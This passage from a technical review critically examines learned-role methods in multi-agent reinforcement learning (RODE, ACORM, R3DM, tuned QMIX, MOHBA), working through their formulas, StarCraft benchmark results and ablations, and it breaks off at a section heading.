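$$z_{\rho_j} = \frac{1}{|A_j|} \sum_{a_k \in A_j} z_{a_k}, \qquad Q_i^{\beta}(\tau_i, \rho_j) = z_{\tau_i}^{\top} z_{\rho_j}$$

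The second formula multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. The agent takes the role with the highest value. With vectors of two numbers instead of 20, and a Zealot whose trajectory vector is (−1, 0.5), a selection could look like this:

| Role | Action vectors | Role vector | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | North (1, 0), east (3, 0) | (2, 0) | −2 |
| Retreat | South (−1, 0), west (−3, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
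| Attack | First Zergling (0, 2), second Zergling (0, 4) | (0, 3) | 1.5 |

The Zealot now has the retreat role, whose policy is a small network of its own. This policy turns the trajectory into another vector, say (−0.5, 2), and scores the role's actions in the same way. South scores 0.5 and west scores 1.5, so the Zealot goes west. An attack on the second Zergling would score 8 with the same vector, but the retreat role contains no attacks, so the Zealot cannot fight until the next role selection.

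Training uses two QMIX-style mixers, one for actions and one for roles. The role mixer learns from the reward collected over all $c$ steps. Wang and colleagues added it because agents select their roles simultaneously and waste much of their damage if they all decide to attack the same type of enemy. After training, each agent selects its role alone. Since all agents use the same selector, two Zealots with nearly the same trajectory will usually get the same role.

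### The groups on two maps

On corridor, the vectors formed three clear clusters, one of attacks, one of moves north and east, and one of moves south and west. The Zerglings are identical, so it matters little which of them a Zealot attacks. Moving north or east on this map brings a Zealot closer to the enemy, while moving south or west takes it away. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where three Stalkers and five Zealots fight three Stalkers and six Zealots, the attacks split into two clusters according to whether the target was a Stalker or a Zealot. The moves north and south also differed from the other moves, since they barely change the distance to the enemy on that map.

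These groups are easy to name, so RODE passes the test of matching human categories more easily than ROMA, whose role names came from watching battles. But someone who had read the list of actions could have written down "attack Stalkers", "attack Zealots" and "move closer" before any training. Wang and colleagues did not test hand-written groups, a comparison that would have shown whether the forward model finds anything that the game's rules don't already make obvious.

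### Results on 14 maps

The researchers ran RODE on all 14 SMAC maps with eight seeds each and compared median win rates. They called an algorithm the best on a map only if it led all others by at least 1/32, about three percentage points. After two million steps, RODE was the best on 10 maps, ahead of QMIX, ROMA and three other algorithms. The researchers reported that it led on all nine hard and super hard maps. In the conference version, published the next year (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), RODE was the best on nine maps, including all five super hard maps and most of the hard ones.

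On the five easy maps, RODE typically needed more training than the others. Wang and colleagues suspect that agents can win these battles by simply fighting, so that RODE's extra exploration is wasted. A later comparison supports the general pattern. Zeng, Peng and Li (2023), in *Effective and Stable Role-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration by Structural Information Principles*, proposed a rival method and ran RODE and QMIX on 13 maps as baselines. These were the average win rates, in percent:

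| Maps | QMIX | RODE |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.4 | 93.5 |
| Hard | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Super hard | 70.3 | 92.7 |

RODE's lead is large only on the super hard maps. Results also vary widely around the averages, with a standard deviation of 39 points for QMIX on those maps. Better-tuned QMIX has since won those maps too.

Wang and colleagues then took a team trained on corridor for five million steps and let it play battles of other sizes without further training of its roles. In a larger battle, each agent has more units to observe, and each new enemy adds an attack action that the team has never used. The researchers therefore showed each agent only the five nearest teammates and the 24 nearest enemies. To handle the new attacks, they collected some samples from the new battle, trained the encoder on them, and looked for old actions with similar effects. They gave each new attack the average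 vector of those actions and assigned it to their role.

The team still won half of its battles with three times as many agents. The project page for *RODE* has a replay of one, in which 18 Zealots fight 36 Zerglings. The odds are better than in training, since each Zealot faces two Zerglings instead of four. When the researchers kept six Zealots and only added enemies, the win rate dropped from 99.2 percent against 24 Zerglings to 25.8 percent against 28 and zero against 30.

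The transfer shows that RODE's roles are not attached to particular agents. Twelve Zealots that were not in training could take up the roles and win with them, as the definition of a role requires. It is unclear whether the transfer depends on roles, because Wang and colleagues did not report how other algorithms would do in the same battles, and any method that uses one network for all agents might transfer to some degree.

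### What happens without the groups

The best evidence about RODE's roles comes from the ablations. Wang and colleagues ran them on the three maps where RODE's lead was largest (corridor, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z), with QMIX's best result on each as a reference line. They varied which actions each role contains, and whether the selector and the policies use the action vectors or ordinary networks that score each option directly.

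| Version | Actions in each role | Action vectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RODE | Grouped by effect | Yes | Well above QMIX |
| No action vectors | Grouped by effect | No | Close to full RODE |
| Random groups | A random subset | Yes | No better than QMIX |
| All actions | Every action | Yes | Clearly below the versions grouped by effect |
| Hierarchy alone | Every action | No | About the same as QMIX |

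The hierarchy of selector and policies contributes little by itself, since the version in the last row has both and performs like QMIX. Shorter lists of actions aren't enough either, because the random groups also shorten them, and the gain appears only when the actions in a group have similar effects. Also giving the networks the action vectors makes a small difference.

A picture of the clusters could not have established this. The clusters on corridor form from early, mostly unskilled play, before the roles have any influence, so they would look just as clear if the agents gained nothing from them. Kolawole and colleagues found such a case when they swapped role vectors. The ablation tests the effect of the roles by changing what they contain and keeping the rest of the algorithm. It is also easier to interpret than ROMA's ablation, because ROMA's role losses partly made up for damage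 done by its own design, while RODE's hierarchy does no such damage without the groups.

The random groups were a weak baseline, however. A random role may contain two moves in opposite directions and an attack on an enemy that is out of range, which could hold a team back. That comparison alone would show only that effect-based groups are better than bad ones. The versions in which every role contains all actions show that the advantage is not just over bad groups, because they are missing no actions and still do worse.

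The groups probably help because they change what the agents try. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the corridor map, where the Zealots must reach the map's edges or a narrow passage before fighting to avoid being surrounded by the Zerglings. Earlier algorithms learned to attack at once, which earns some reward but loses the battle. Before any enemy is in range, a Zealot can stop or move in four directions. If it chooses at random, the chance that it moves north or east five times in a row is (2/5)⁵, about 1 percent. In RODE, if one of three roles contains only those two moves, a selector that picks roles at random sends the Zealot north or east for five steps one time in three. A team that explores like this reaches distant places far more often and can learn that they are useful.

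Role frequencies during training fit this account. The two movement roles became more common at first, then less common as the team settled on a strategy. The roles may therefore mostly help the team learn, and the trained team may need them less. One could test this by letting each trained agent choose among all actions.

For a trained agent, RODE's roles partly pass the test of effect under intervention by construction, because each role restricts the agent to a group of actions. A Zealot assigned the retreat role can only move south or west, or take whatever outlier actions the role contains. ROMA's roles do not guarantee such an effect. But this effect only confirms the restriction. It would be more informative to know whether the Zealot retreats at the right moment and in the better of the two directions, which the ablations do not show because they measure only win rates.

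### Settings that people choose

Wang and colleagues present RODE as a way to discover roles, but they set the number of roles by hand. According to the appendix, they used three roles on maps where all enemies are of the same type, five where the types differ, and two where there is only one enemy. So when attacks on 3s5z_vs_3s6z split by enemy type, the researchers had already allowed extra roles because the enemy types differed. The forward model still had to separate the Stalker attacks from the Zealot attacks, and it did, but k-means might have merged them if it had been given only three groups.

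The RODE paper mentions that a more advanced clustering method could remove the need to set the number of roles. Zeng and colleagues claim that RODE's performance is highly sensitive to this number, but they show no experiment that varies it in RODE. On one map, 2c_vs_64zg, they replaced their own way of finding roles with k-means, and the results became worse and less stable. They present not needing this setting as their method's main advantage, so an independent test would be useful. ACORM, from *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), scored about the same with two to five groups, but it groups agents, not actions.

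The researchers also decide how long a role lasts. They tried intervals of 3, 5, 7 and 10 steps on four maps and found that the choice significantly affected performance, with 5 or 7 typically giving satisfactory results. A RODE agent cannot change its role within an interval, so keeping a role for that long is not evidence that the role is stable. A stable role would be one that an agent selects several times in a row.

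In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the selector, which has a memory of the trajectory, with one that uses only the current observation. ROMA's role encoder also lacks this memory. The original selector generally did better, but on 10m_vs_11m the one without memory matched it at an interval of 7 and did better at the other intervals. They left this interaction to future work.

### One seed on each map

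There is little evidence on whether separate runs learn the same groups. Wang and colleagues show the action vectors for two maps, with one seed for each. They say that similar clusters appear on all the maps and are robust across seeds, but they give no numbers. The claim is plausible because the groups depend more on the game's rules than on the team's strategy, and the rules don't change between runs.

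It would be easy to check whether different runs learn the same groups, and easier than for ROMA, because "move north" is the same action in every run. A researcher could compare the groups of two runs directly with the adjusted Rand index. On corridor, though, the index could hide an important difference. Suppose that both runs put the 24 attacks in one group, but the first pairs north with east and south with west, while the second pairs north with south and east with west. The second run no longer separates approaching from retreating, which is the purpose of the two movement roles. Without the stop and do-nothing actions, there are 28 actions and 378 pairs of actions. In each run, 278 pairs have both actions in the same group, and 276 of these pairs are the same in both runs. The adjusted index is 0.97, or nearly perfect agreement, because the attacks outnumber the moves. For the four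 moves alone, it is −0.5.

Two runs could find the same action groups and still learn different strategies. One team might send all six Zealots to the edges, while another holds the passage. Wang and colleagues show the selected roles for a single battle.

### Whether the Zealots divide the work

That battle, on corridor, is the best place to look for a division of labor because the six Zealots are identical. At the start, all six select the same role, which takes them to the edges of the map. One of them, agent A, then attracts most of the Zerglings, leaving its teammates to face the few that remain. After killing agent A, the Zerglings go through the passage, and the surviving Zealots attack them, alternating between the attack and retreat roles to draw off some of the enemies and kill them.

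Any spectator would call agent A the decoy, the clearest specialized job in the battle, but RODE has no role for it. Agent A started in the same role as every other agent and could choose from the same three groups of actions. It became the decoy because of where it went and how the Zerglings responded. "Decoy" is a role only in the everyday sense, a description that an observer adds, as it would be for a QMIX agent.

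The learned roles are closer to phases of the battle. Each describes what a Zealot does for the next five steps, and the Zealots often do the same thing together. A simple measure of the division of labor would be how many bits an agent's identity gives about its role at a given step. This is zero when all six have the same role, as at the start here, and would be one if three attacked while three retreated. A division of labor would also require agents to keep their roles for a while. Wang and colleagues did not calculate anything like this.

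It is even uncertain which role goes with which phase. In the account of the battle, role 2 takes the Zealots to the edges and role 0 is the retreat. The explanation that follows swaps the two roles, and the project page has the swapped version. This is probably a slip in the numbering, but the action groups don't show which version is right. They specify only directions, "north or east" and "south or west", and the purpose of moving in a direction, such as not being surrounded, depends on the situation.

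The map 3s5z_vs_3s6z may be a better candidate for a real division of labor. Wang and colleagues attribute RODE's faster learning there to the split between attacking Zealots and attacking Stalkers, which gives each policy a simpler problem to learn. The roles would correspond to jobs if some agents kept to one type of target throughout a battle, but the researchers don't report which agents selected which role. If the team's Stalkers always took one role and its Zealots the other, unit type would be enough to predict the division.

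## ACORM and R3DM, and a retuned baseline without roles

ROMA and RODE both made their case by beating QMIX, so the case depends on how well the researchers had trained QMIX. Hu and colleagues kept QMIX's basic design, which has no role variable, and changed only the settings and standard techniques of its training. The team then won maps on which its median win rate had been zero. These are the median win rates, in percent:

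| Map | QMIX before | Nearly the same settings on all maps | Settings tuned for each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 84 | 93 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 75 | 93 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

None of the changes involves roles. On corridor, replacing the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the network) raised the win rate by 100 percentage points. Reducing the share of random actions over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but stretching this to a million steps made training collapse. Widening the network from 64 to 256 values added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The gain from longer exploration is particularly relevant to RODE, whose action groups probably help by making the team explore better.

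Hu and colleagues also retested several methods that had been reported to beat QMIX. After the same search for good settings, QMIX had the highest average win rate on the hard and super hard maps. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z it won 75 percent of games, against 68 for QPLEX and 56 for WQMIX, two methods that loosen QMIX's restriction on the mixer. They did not retest ROMA or RODE, so this work doesn't show how a role learner would do after an equally thorough search.

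### Training budgets and the speed of learning

The tuned teams trained on ten million samples, while RODE's main comparison stopped at two million. A defender of roles can therefore argue that RODE reaches the same performance with a fifth of the experience. That would be an advantage for robots, where every trial takes time. The argument is weaker for ROMA, whose roles on MMM2 developed over ten million steps.

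Counting samples can also mislead. Hu and colleagues split the number of samples $S$ into three factors:

$$S = E \cdot P \cdot I$$

$E$ is the length of a battle in steps, $P$ the number of battles run in parallel, and $I$ the number of learning rounds. Hu and colleagues ran eight battles in parallel. If a battle lasts 100 steps, ten million samples give 12,500 rounds. A method that plays one battle at a time would get 20,000 rounds from two million samples. For a fixed number of samples, they found that fewer parallel battles gave better play but made training longer and less stable. The tuned QMIX team therefore trained on more samples than RODE's team, but possibly not for more learning rounds.

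Hu and colleagues also used a later version of StarCraft II than earlier studies, and they warn against comparing the win rates directly. A fair test of the reply would be to train a role learner and a tuned QMIX on the same version of the game, with the same budget, and compare their whole learning curves.

If the role learner did better in that comparison, its roles would help explain how the team learned to play well, as RODE's may, but not necessarily what the trained team does.

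### From win rates to roles

A higher win rate for a team with learned roles does not show that the roles explain its success. A role learner usually adds several things at once, such as extra networks, extra losses or attention, and any of them may produce the gain. The gap may also come from a poorly tuned baseline, since tuned QMIX can win on these maps without any role variable.

This result doesn't show that a team with roles makes no use of them. Two teams may each win 93 percent of their battles, one by relying on its role vectors and the other without any. The result also doesn't show that the QMIX team has no division of labor. An agent can do a distinct job without having a role of its own, as RODE's decoy did on the corridor map.

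To find out, someone would have to measure how the tuned team plays, for instance whether the same agents draw fire throughout a battle. Hu and colleagues report win rates and learning curves but not tactics.

### What blind teams imply for roles on the older maps

The blind teams that Ellis and colleagues trained reveal a different problem with the old maps. The four maps where the teams failed completely are corridor, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

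The critique therefore affects the role learners unevenly. RODE's ablations used three of the four maps on which blind teams fail, so its gains there came in battles where agents have to react to what they see. ROMA's best-known roles come from 10m_vs_11m and MMM2, where a team can achieve at least partial success by following a memorized schedule.

On a map like that, an observer can misread a role. ROMA's healthiest Marines went forward at step 8. If nearly every battle unfolds alike, the same few Marines will tend to be healthiest at that step. "The healthiest go forward" and "Marines 2 and 7 go forward at step 8" then fit the recordings equally well, and recording more battles would not show which is right. This is an inference from Ellis and colleagues' result, since they tested policies and not roles. It suggests that a role should predict behavior better than a lookup table of agent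 numbers and time steps, which is a harder baseline than unit type.

The random battles of SMACv2 help distinguish the two descriptions, because agent 9 may be a Medivac in one battle and a Marine in the next. The blind team failed on all the SMACv2 maps. Ellis and colleagues also repeated their test of recovering QMIX's team estimates on these maps. Hiding all information about the units raised the error by at least 12 percent of the average estimate, compared with at most 7 percent on the old maps. Enemy health was the most useful single feature throughout the new battles. A role that kept its meaning on SMACv2 would be much more convincing than one from MMM2.

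### How ACORM learns roles

ACORM, the method in *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, computes a role from an agent's history, whereas ROMA uses only the current observation. A network with a memory uses each new observation and the agent's last action to update the agent embedding, a summary of 128 numbers. A second network, the role encoder, turns the embedding into a role of 64 numbers.

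At regular intervals during training, k-means sorts the agents into $K$ clusters by their embeddings. A contrastive loss, which pulls some vectors together and pushes others apart, then acts on the roles. For agent $i$ in cluster $C$ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(z_i^\top W z_j)}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(z_i^\top W z_j) + \sum_{j \notin C} \exp(z_i^\top W z_j)}$$

where $z_i$ is the agent's role, $j$ runs over its teammates, and $W$ is a matrix that training also adjusts. The products measure how well two roles match.

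Suppose each role is a vector of two numbers and $W$ leaves the vectors unchanged. A Marine has the role (1, 0), another Marine in its cluster has (2, 0), and a Medivac in a different cluster has (0, 1). The first Marine's matches with the other two are 2 and 0, and their exponentials are 7.39 and 1. The loss is −log(7.39 / 8.39), about 0.13. If the Medivac also had the role (2, 0), the loss would be 0.69, and training would push the Medivac's role away from the first Marine's.

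ACORM derives this loss from the mutual information between an agent's role and its representation. The bound can show at most log $K$ of mutual information, which is about 1.58 bits for three clusters. The derivation also assumes that true roles exist and produce the agents' behavior. Those roles are unknown in practice, so ACORM uses k-means clusters in their place. Since k-means computes the clusters from the same embeddings that the role encoder receives, a low loss shows that the roles match the clusters, but not that the clusters are jobs. K-means returns $K$ groups even from data that have no groups in them.

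The roles also enter the mixer. An attention mechanism compares a summary of the whole battle with every agent's role and gives agent $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of the match. The weighted sum of the roles, together with the state of the battle, then determines how the mixer combines the agents' scores. Four such comparisons, called heads, run side by side.

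### ACORM's results and ablations

With five seeds per map, ACORM outperformed QMIX and six other methods on all the super hard maps and most of the others. Its lead was largest on MMM2, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor. Its win rate also rose faster on those three maps in the first million steps, which is the best evidence that it learns faster. ACORM also beat QMIX on three attacking exercises in a football simulator, and a version built on MAPPO beat plain MAPPO.

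In ACORM's experiments, the share of random actions fell over 80,000 steps, close to the 100,000 that Hu and colleagues found too short for QMIX on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. A slower decline might have slowed QMIX in the first million steps and helped it later, so the early lead over QMIX may be real. But the comparison is weak evidence of how well a team without roles can perform at its best.

The ablations removed the contrastive loss, the attention, or both the attention and the network that summarizes the battle's history. Each version did worse than full ACORM, but the versions without the contrastive loss or without attention still did clearly better than QMIX on the super hard maps. Removing both the attention and the history summary gave nearly the same results as removing the attention alone, so that part of the gain came from the attention rather than the summary.

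The version without the contrastive loss is the most informative about whether roles explain the lead. Nothing in it pushes the vectors to form groups, yet it kept part of the lead. That part must come from something else, perhaps the attention, which also accounted for most of the gain in Hong's experiments with unit-type labels. The loss did raise the win rate and made results vary less between seeds. RODE's ablation with random groups went further, because it randomized only the content of the roles and kept the rest of the method. The equivalent for ACORM would be training with random clusters.

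### What ACORM's clusters show

The role pictures come from battles on MMM2. At step 1 of one battle, the two Marauders formed one group and six Marines formed another. At step 12, the Marauders had joined five Marines who were concentrating their fire, while Marines 3 and 5, both badly hurt, stood apart. At step 40, five Marines were still attacking, and the Marauders and Marine 5 were in a group of dead units.

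ACORM calls these groups roles, including "the wounded" and "the dead", though being dead is a condition rather than a job. Unit type explains the groups at step 1, health explains much of the grouping at step 12, and being alive or dead explains much of it at step 40. The attacking group is more interesting because it combines two unit types that were doing the same thing. Marine 3 was back in that group at step 40, so membership is not a fixed property of the agent either, and different agents can join.

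Another picture shows the agents at step 10 in four clusters, {0, 1, 2, 3}, {5}, {4, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. Agents 0 and 1 are the Marauders, agent 9 is the Medivac, and the rest are Marines. Of the 45 pairs of agents, 12 share a cluster, 22 share a unit type, and 8 share both. By chance, 12 × 22 / 45, or about 5.9, pairs would share both. The adjusted Rand index is therefore (8 − 5.9) / (17 − 5.9), or about 0.19, where 17 is the mean of 12 and 22. The clusters at that step did not simply match unit type, although health, position or the lookup table might still account for them.

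The clean gaps between groups in these pictures are weaker evidence than they look, because the contrastive loss trains the role encoder to produce them. At steps 1 and 12, the agent embeddings were crowded together, but the roles computed from them lay far apart.

The ACORM paper also interprets the attention weights as signs of tactics. One head gave its largest weights to the Medivac and to units with low health, which the paper describes as a pattern of injury and rescue. The Marauders' weights were high at first and then fell as the Marines took over the attack. These weights may show which agents mattered to the team's value estimate, but they belong to the mixer, which the agents don't use after training, so a trained Medivac doesn't use them to decide whom to heal.

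### R3DM: rewarding roles that change what happens next

*R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of two drones and two fires. If both drones have seen the same things so far, a method that derives roles from the past will give them the same role, and both may fly to the same fire. Goel and colleagues want a role to shape what an agent does next. Their method keeps ACORM's clusters and contrastive loss and adds an intrinsic reward, which the training program computes itself and adds to the game's reward.

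In the form that they ran, the intrinsic reward of agent $i$ is

$$\beta_3\, D_{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tau_i, z_i) \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_j \pi(\cdot \mid \tau_i, z_j)\Big) + \beta_1 \log q(o'_i \mid \tau_i, a_i, z_i) - \log p(o'_i \mid \tau_i, a_i)$$

For agent $i$, $\tau_i$ is the trajectory, $z_i$ the role, $a_i$ the action and $o'_i$ the next observation. $N$ is the number of agents, and $\pi$ turns an agent's action scores into probabilities. Two learned models predict the next observation, and only $q$ receives the role.

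The first term compares the agent's action probabilities under its own role with the average over all the team's roles. Suppose a drone on a team of two would fly left with probability 0.9 under its own role and 0.1 under its partner's. The average is 0.5, and the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. The divergence would be zero if the role made no difference. Training therefore rewards agents for responding to a swap of roles, which neither ROMA nor ACORM does. Of these methods, this one comes closest to building in an effect under intervention, but it rewards any response, even one that doesn't match the role's name. Goel and colleagues do not report swapping roles after training.

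The two remaining terms are harder to connect with roles. The game doesn't record the agents' roles, and an agent computes its role from its own history. Given the history and the action, the role can't help a perfect model predict the next observation, so perfect models would have $q = p$. The two terms then reduce to $(\beta_1 - 1) \log p$, which is zero when $\beta_1$ is 1. If $\beta_1$ is below 1, this rewards agents for reaching observations that the model gives low probability, and if it is above 1, it favors more probable ones.

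Goel and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 2 on MMM2 and 5m_vs_6m, and to 0.5 or 0.2 on five of their six SMACv2 maps. They describe it as a trade-off between diverse trajectories and role-specific ones. Real models are imperfect, and a role may help a small network by giving it a ready-made summary of the past. Still, on most of the SMACv2 maps, this part of the reward may act largely as an exploration bonus.

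The reward doesn't make the two drones in the example take different roles either. If their histories were identical, they would still get identical roles, because the same encoder computes both. They need some small difference, such as in their positions, which the reward can then turn into different behavior.

### R3DM's results and ablations

Goel and colleagues compared R3DM with QMIX, ACORM and four other methods on six SMAC and six SMACv2 maps, with five seeds. They report final win rates up to 20 percent higher, with the clearest gains on corridor, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z. In SMACv2's five-against-five battles, R3DM won about as often as ACORM on two maps and more often on the third. In the ten-against-eleven battles, R3DM was ahead on two of the three maps, but none of the methods made much progress in these battles.

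The intrinsic reward has four weights, three of which vary from map to map. Switching QMIX from nearly uniform settings to separate ones for each map added 9 points on 6h_vs_8z and 18 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. A gain of up to 20 percent is about that size, so an equally carefully tuned baseline is needed to tell how much of it comes from the roles.

All the ablations used 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Without the intrinsic reward, R3DM is the same as ACORM, which did worse than the full version. Without the contrastive loss, R3DM did worse than the full version but better than ACORM, so the new reward helps even when nothing sorts the roles into groups. Predicting two steps ahead instead of one brought no significant gain, and predicting five or ten made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to accumulating prediction errors. R3DM therefore ties a role to a future of only one step, while a job such as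 luring the enemy away lasts for much of a battle.

Goel and colleagues show one battle each for ACORM and R3DM. They place the battles on 3s5z_vs_3s6z in the text but on another map in the figure caption. At step 1, both teams had clearly separate role clusters. By step 20, ACORM's agents were all attacking together, and they went on to lose. In R3DM's battle, one Stalker drew three Zealots away while the rest of the team split in two and killed the weakened enemy.

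The ACORM battle shows that agents in different clusters can still behave alike. The R3DM battle does show a division of labor, because unit type alone can't explain why one of three Stalkers acted as the lure. But the comparison covers only one battle for each method, and R3DM won its battle while ACORM lost.

### The number of roles and agreement across runs

People choose the number of roles for both methods. ACORM used three except in tests that varied the number, and R3DM used three on most maps, four on one and five on 5m_vs_6m. With five clusters for five Marines, each Marine is its own cluster, so the role adds no information beyond the agent's number. ACORM did slightly worse on that map with five clusters.

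Otherwise the number of clusters hardly mattered for ACORM, and R3DM's final win rates on 3s5z_vs_3s6z did not differ significantly between two and eight clusters, though learning was fastest with three. The ACORM paper takes this as a sign of robustness, which it is if the goal is to win battles. But it also means that the win rate can't distinguish a team with two roles from one with eight, so it can't be used to find out which jobs the team has. In ACORM's figures, all seven Marines were grouped together when there were three clusters, although their roles formed a healthier and a weaker subgroup, and were split into three groups when there were five.

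Neither paper measures how well the learned roles agree across runs. The papers use the five seeds to average win rates, and the role pictures show individual battles. The check suggested for ROMA, which compares the encoders of two runs on the same recordings, would work for both methods and take little compute, since the trained encoders already exist.

Hong comes closer to such a check, although the roles in that study are unit types that Hong supplied by hand. The Marine gave the Medivac slightly more weight than the Marauder, averaging 0.527 to 0.473 with a spread between seeds of 0.072. When Hong removed the network component that lets the data about teammates influence each other, the Marine instead favored the Marauder in four of five seeds, by 0.751 to 0.249. A pattern that recurs across seeds may therefore reflect the network as much as the task.

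Newer methods win so often on the old maps that win rates there are even less useful as evidence. *HySTAR* (2026), which estimates how much each agent contributed to the team's reward, reports win rates of 98.5 percent on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 98.3 percent on 6h_vs_8z. In discussing another task, where agents must spread out over landmarks, it uses "complementary spatial roles" to mean which agent covers which place. Finding roles by clustering trajectories has also been applied to teams of language models, for example in *ExRole*.

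## MOHBA: behavior clusters found after training

ROMA, RODE, ACORM and R3DM build roles into the agents. MOHBA (Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer), by Omidshafiei and colleagues, is applied after training and uses only recorded states and actions. It doesn't need the reward, the agents' networks or any information about the training algorithm, so in principle it could analyze a QMIX team. It can also compare teams from many training runs, which the role visualizations of those four methods did not do.

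### How MOHBA summarizes a recording

MOHBA assumes that hidden codes, each a vector of four or eight numbers, lie behind the behavior in each recording. A joint code describes what the whole team is doing, and a local code for each agent describes that agent's part. The joint code influences the local codes, and each local code influences one agent's actions.

Two kinds of network learn these codes together. The encoders take a complete recording and output the codes. The imitation policies take the current state and an agent's local code, and try to reproduce the action that the agent took. Leaving out the averages, training raises the quantity

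$$J = \sum_{t,i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t, z^i) - \beta \Big[ \sum_i D_{KL}\big(q(z^i \mid \tau) \,\|\, p(z^i \mid z)\big) + D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau) \,\|\, p(z)\big) \Big]$$

where $z$ is the joint code, $z^i$ the local code of agent $i$, $\tau$ the recording, and $q$ and $p$ the distributions from the encoders and from the model's expectations.

The sum on the left is the reconstruction term, which is high when the imitation policies assign high probability to what the agents did. The sum inside the brackets penalizes local codes that the joint code does not predict, which connects the two levels. The last term penalizes joint codes that deviate from a mixture of eight bell curves, whose shapes MOHBA also learns.

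If an agent starts at a crossroads and, across all recordings, goes left, right and straight ahead equally often, an imitation policy without a code can do no better than give each direction a probability of 1/3. The reconstruction term for that step is then log(1/3), or −1.10. With a code that indicates the direction, the probability may rise to 0.9 and the term to −0.11, a gain of about 1. The weight $\beta$ was 0.01 or 0.0001, so if the code adds 2 nats of divergence, the penalty is at most 0.02, much less than the gain.

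The encoder receives the whole recording, including the actions that the policies must reproduce. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the code summarizes past behavior well, but not that it could predict what the agent will do next. Giving an imitation policy a different code would test that policy rather than the agent.

### Three agents and three hills

In the simplest study, three agents start at the same point and earn a reward for climbing any of three equally distant hills. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained the team 50 times from different seeds and recorded an episode every 200 training steps. The resulting 25,000 recordings, each 50 steps long, range from clumsy early attempts to the behavior at the end of training.

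One cluster of joint codes contained recordings in which the agents had not yet settled on a hill. In another, all three agents climbed the top-left hill. In a third, agents 0 and 2 preferred the bottom-left hill and agent 1 preferred the one on the right. Each agent's local codes formed three main clusters, because different runs had led it to different hills. Agent 1 behaved the same way in two runs with similar final rewards, but agents 0 and 2 did not.

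The agents start together and the hills are equally far away, so no agent has a reason to prefer a particular hill. Chance events early in training presumably determine which agent takes which hill, so agent 1 might take the hill on the right in one run but not in the next.

The agents may not be dividing any work here. Three agents can settle on three hills in 27 ways. All three share a hill in 3 of them, exactly two share one in 18, and each has its own in 6. If every agent chose independently and at random, about 11 of 50 runs would end with one agent on each hill, give or take 3. A spectator would probably think those teams had agreed to spread out. Counting the runs of each kind would show whether the agents avoid one another, but Omidshafiei and colleagues do not report that count.

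Other studies have found a similar dependence on chance. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) followed identical learners that started with a weight of 0.25 on each of four market conditions. After 500 rounds, one had a weight of 0.82 on rising markets and another had 0.75 on sideways markets. The paper traces this to random early wins, since winning a few rounds in one condition makes a learner better at that condition.

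Whether agents specialize at all seems to depend more on the task. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) describes about 1,400 training runs in which agents learned to make onion soup in 48 small kitchens, with ten seeds for each combination of kitchen and recipe. The researchers varied the walls and the number of pots, which had affected specialization most in an earlier experiment, and report that these features can encourage or prevent specialized roles. As with ROMA, whether a team specializes is a separate question from which agent gets which part. The hill study suggests that which agent gets which part can change from run to run when the agents start out alike.

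### Three clusters instead of four

The hill-climbing agents could ignore each other, but the two agents in a second game had to coordinate. The playing field contains two circular regions, A and B. At every step, each agent earns 1 if both are in A or if one is in A and the other in B. Otherwise they earn nothing, including when both are in B.

Omidshafiei and colleagues again trained 50 teams. Each agent's local codes formed two clusters, one for region A and one for region B. Of the four possible combinations, the joint codes formed dominant clusters for only three, the ones that earn a reward. If these three were equally common, knowing one agent's region would give about 0.25 bits of information about the other's. The joint code captures this dependence, which two separate lists of behaviors would miss. Two of the three clusters are the same division of labor with the agents swapped.

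A reader can predict the combinations from the reward rules, so this result confirms that MOHBA can recover a known structure but adds nothing new.

The same game shows why it matters when behavior is recorded. In one run, the pair kept the same joint behavior throughout training. In another, agent 0 settled on a region while agent 1 kept changing its behavior, and the pair switched between two clusters. Recording only the final policy of this run would not have shown that agent 1's behavior never settled.

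The researchers also compared MOHBA with two simpler methods. One, a flat autoencoder, drops the local codes and gives the joint code directly to every imitation policy. The other trains a network with memory to predict each next action, then groups recordings by the network's final memory state. Action error measures how badly a method reproduces the agents' actions, and cluster spread is the average distance between a recording and the mean of its cluster. Lower is better for both.

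| Method | Action error, hills | Cluster spread, hills | Action error, regions | Cluster spread, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOHBA | 1.3 | 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.16 |
| Flat autoencoder | 6.9 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| Next-action prediction | 4.8 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.34 |

The flat autoencoder's clusters were as tight as MOHBA's, and it also found the three clusters in the game with two regions. The local codes are therefore not needed to find joint behaviors, but they show which agent accounts for the difference between two joint clusters.

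The gap in action error is harder to interpret. With three agents and codes of eight numbers, MOHBA's imitation policies receive 24 numbers and the flat autoencoder's receive eight. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that longer codes improved MOHBA's reconstructions, so some of its lead may come from the extra numbers rather than the hierarchy. The next-action predictor is limited in a different way because it cannot use the rest of the recording.

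### What the codes retain

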